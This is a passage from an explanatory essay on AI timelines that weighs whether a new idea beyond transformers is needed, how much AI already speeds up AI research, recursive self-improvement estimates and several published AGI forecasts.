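Other critics point to existing alternatives to the transformer. Several, including Mamba and RWKV, replace standard attention with a running summary of the text, and they perform about as well as transformers but not much better. Data and computing power may limit all these systems more than their design does, but the limit could also come from their shared method of learning to predict text by gradient descent. The results are good evidence against large gains from rearranging a language model, but weak evidence about a system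 that learns differently.

The missing part might be outside the cortex. Beren Millidge, who has worked on both brains and AI, thinks machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. A commenter suggests that language models may lack an equivalent of the regions beneath the cortex. In that case, strong AI could be a language model with some additions, which companies could develop much faster than a complete replacement for language models.

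Byrnes does not defend his most important premise, that language models will never reach strong AI. When he published his argument, one commenter complained that OpenAI's o3 model got more than 95 percent of even slightly difficult proofs wrong. Little more than a year later, the best models were solving research-level problems. Although nobody has reported an AI system passing Byrnes's test of founding and running a billion-dollar company by itself, recent progress makes his premise harder to justify.

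### How much AI already speeds up AI research

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day its research staff worked. In August, researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had more computing power.

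These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how fast research advances. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures. Its researchers also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives results from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's findings from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the test's range fifteen months later. But faster work in one area creates queues in another, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

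Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this effect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose programming takes up 40 percent of the time in a research project, and AI makes programming ten times faster. The project would then go only 1.56 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the project would go only 1.67 times faster.

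Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's help could make progress accelerate without any growth in human staff or computing power. Better AI helps researchers improve training methods, and better methods produce better AI. By their estimate, this loop sustains an acceleration if

1 × r × 6.5 > 1.

The 1 is there because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on Epoch's capabilities index when its training computation grows by a factor of e. The unknown, r, is how much each extra point increases research effort. r has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

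To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a wider survey of technical workers that found 1.4- to 2-fold gains.

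A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If its strength, k, stays constant, training methods eventually improve 1/(1 − k) times as fast as they would without AI's help. A fourfold productivity gain gives a k of about 0.56 and makes progress 2.3 times as fast. A twofold gain gives a k of about 0.28 and makes progress 1.4 times as fast.

But k is probably rising, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors say that the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the loop. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

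### New concepts or only engineering?

People still decide what OpenAI works on and which ideas it pursues. Very little of its agents' output is high-level planning, and most of it is code, technical help and monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents may remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments, than at improving scores on existing tests. An agent that makes a program run faster can measure the gain immediately and try again, but a new network design may need a large, expensive training run before anyone knows whether it is better. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An agent limited to small experiments could therefore have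 badly underestimated that advantage.

Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each costing $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Further improvements to that part can't bring the total below $50 million until someone improves the other.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much more dramatic result from a simple simulation, in which fully automated software research and 5 percent automation in other fields make growth explosive within six years. But if a major idea is missing, AI may need it before it can fully automate research. A system that can't learn a job over several months, for example, might never replace a senior researcher.

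Some evidence suggests that AI can help with concepts too. In a study led by Chenglei Si at Stanford, experts rated a language model's research ideas higher than ideas from other experts. When the team later paid researchers to carry out both sets of ideas, ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Anthropic has also compared its models with its researchers at choosing a project's next step. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.

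Choosing the next step in an existing project is still much easier than inventing something like attention. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, comparable to search engines and software libraries. But a tool that runs thousands of experiments could find an important idea by accident. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is working only to raise its test scores and discovers a form of continual learning, an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its parameters while in use.

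The delay depends heavily on whether AI helps with discovery. The table's assumptions are nine years to find the idea (Alexander's median for one as big as the transformer), two years for development, and four years for everything else.

| What AI makes twice as fast | Finding the idea | Developing it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| Development only | 9 years | 1 year | 6 years |
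| Discovery and development | 4.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |

Even if Byrnes is right and development takes almost no time, the delay falls only from seven years to five. The evidence so far is strongest for faster engineering, which affects the delay least.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project's latest update forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's simplest model, Daniel Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. He expects the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about spring 2028.

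The project expects an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to come later. Its model doesn't include a separate wait for a missing idea, which amounts to assuming that researchers either need no new idea or find it soon enough to keep the trend going. The forecasters adjust the model's results to allow for surprises. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowers the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 percent to 60 percent. All the dates also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, with no pauses for safety or regulation.

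Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about general AI. In July 2026, its users forecast that a "weakly general" system would arrive in August 2028 and a stronger one in October 2032. The first has to pass a simple version of Turing's imitation game and tests of language and school mathematics, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The second has to pass a two-hour imitation game against expert questioners, answer questions in many academic subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. A missing idea would delay these dates only if one of the tests required it. Neither set of tests includes learning a job over several months, so developers might pass every test without solving continual learning.

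The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a more demanding definition. To qualify, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median expert gave such AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

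| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | How a missing idea affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, simplest model | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | About spring 2028 | Only by slowing the trend |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | August 2028 | Only if a test requires the idea |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 | Only if a test requires the idea |
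| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Through each expert's own judgment |

The different definitions explain some of the 22 years between the earliest and latest dates, because an AI could replace programmers long before it outperformed the best lawyers and managers. Beliefs about missing ideas may explain some of the rest. Alexander's formula gives a median wait of 22 years for two ideas as big as the transformer, and two years of development would bring the date to 2050. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but someone who thought that two such ideas were missing and that AI would do little to help find them would expect about the same date.
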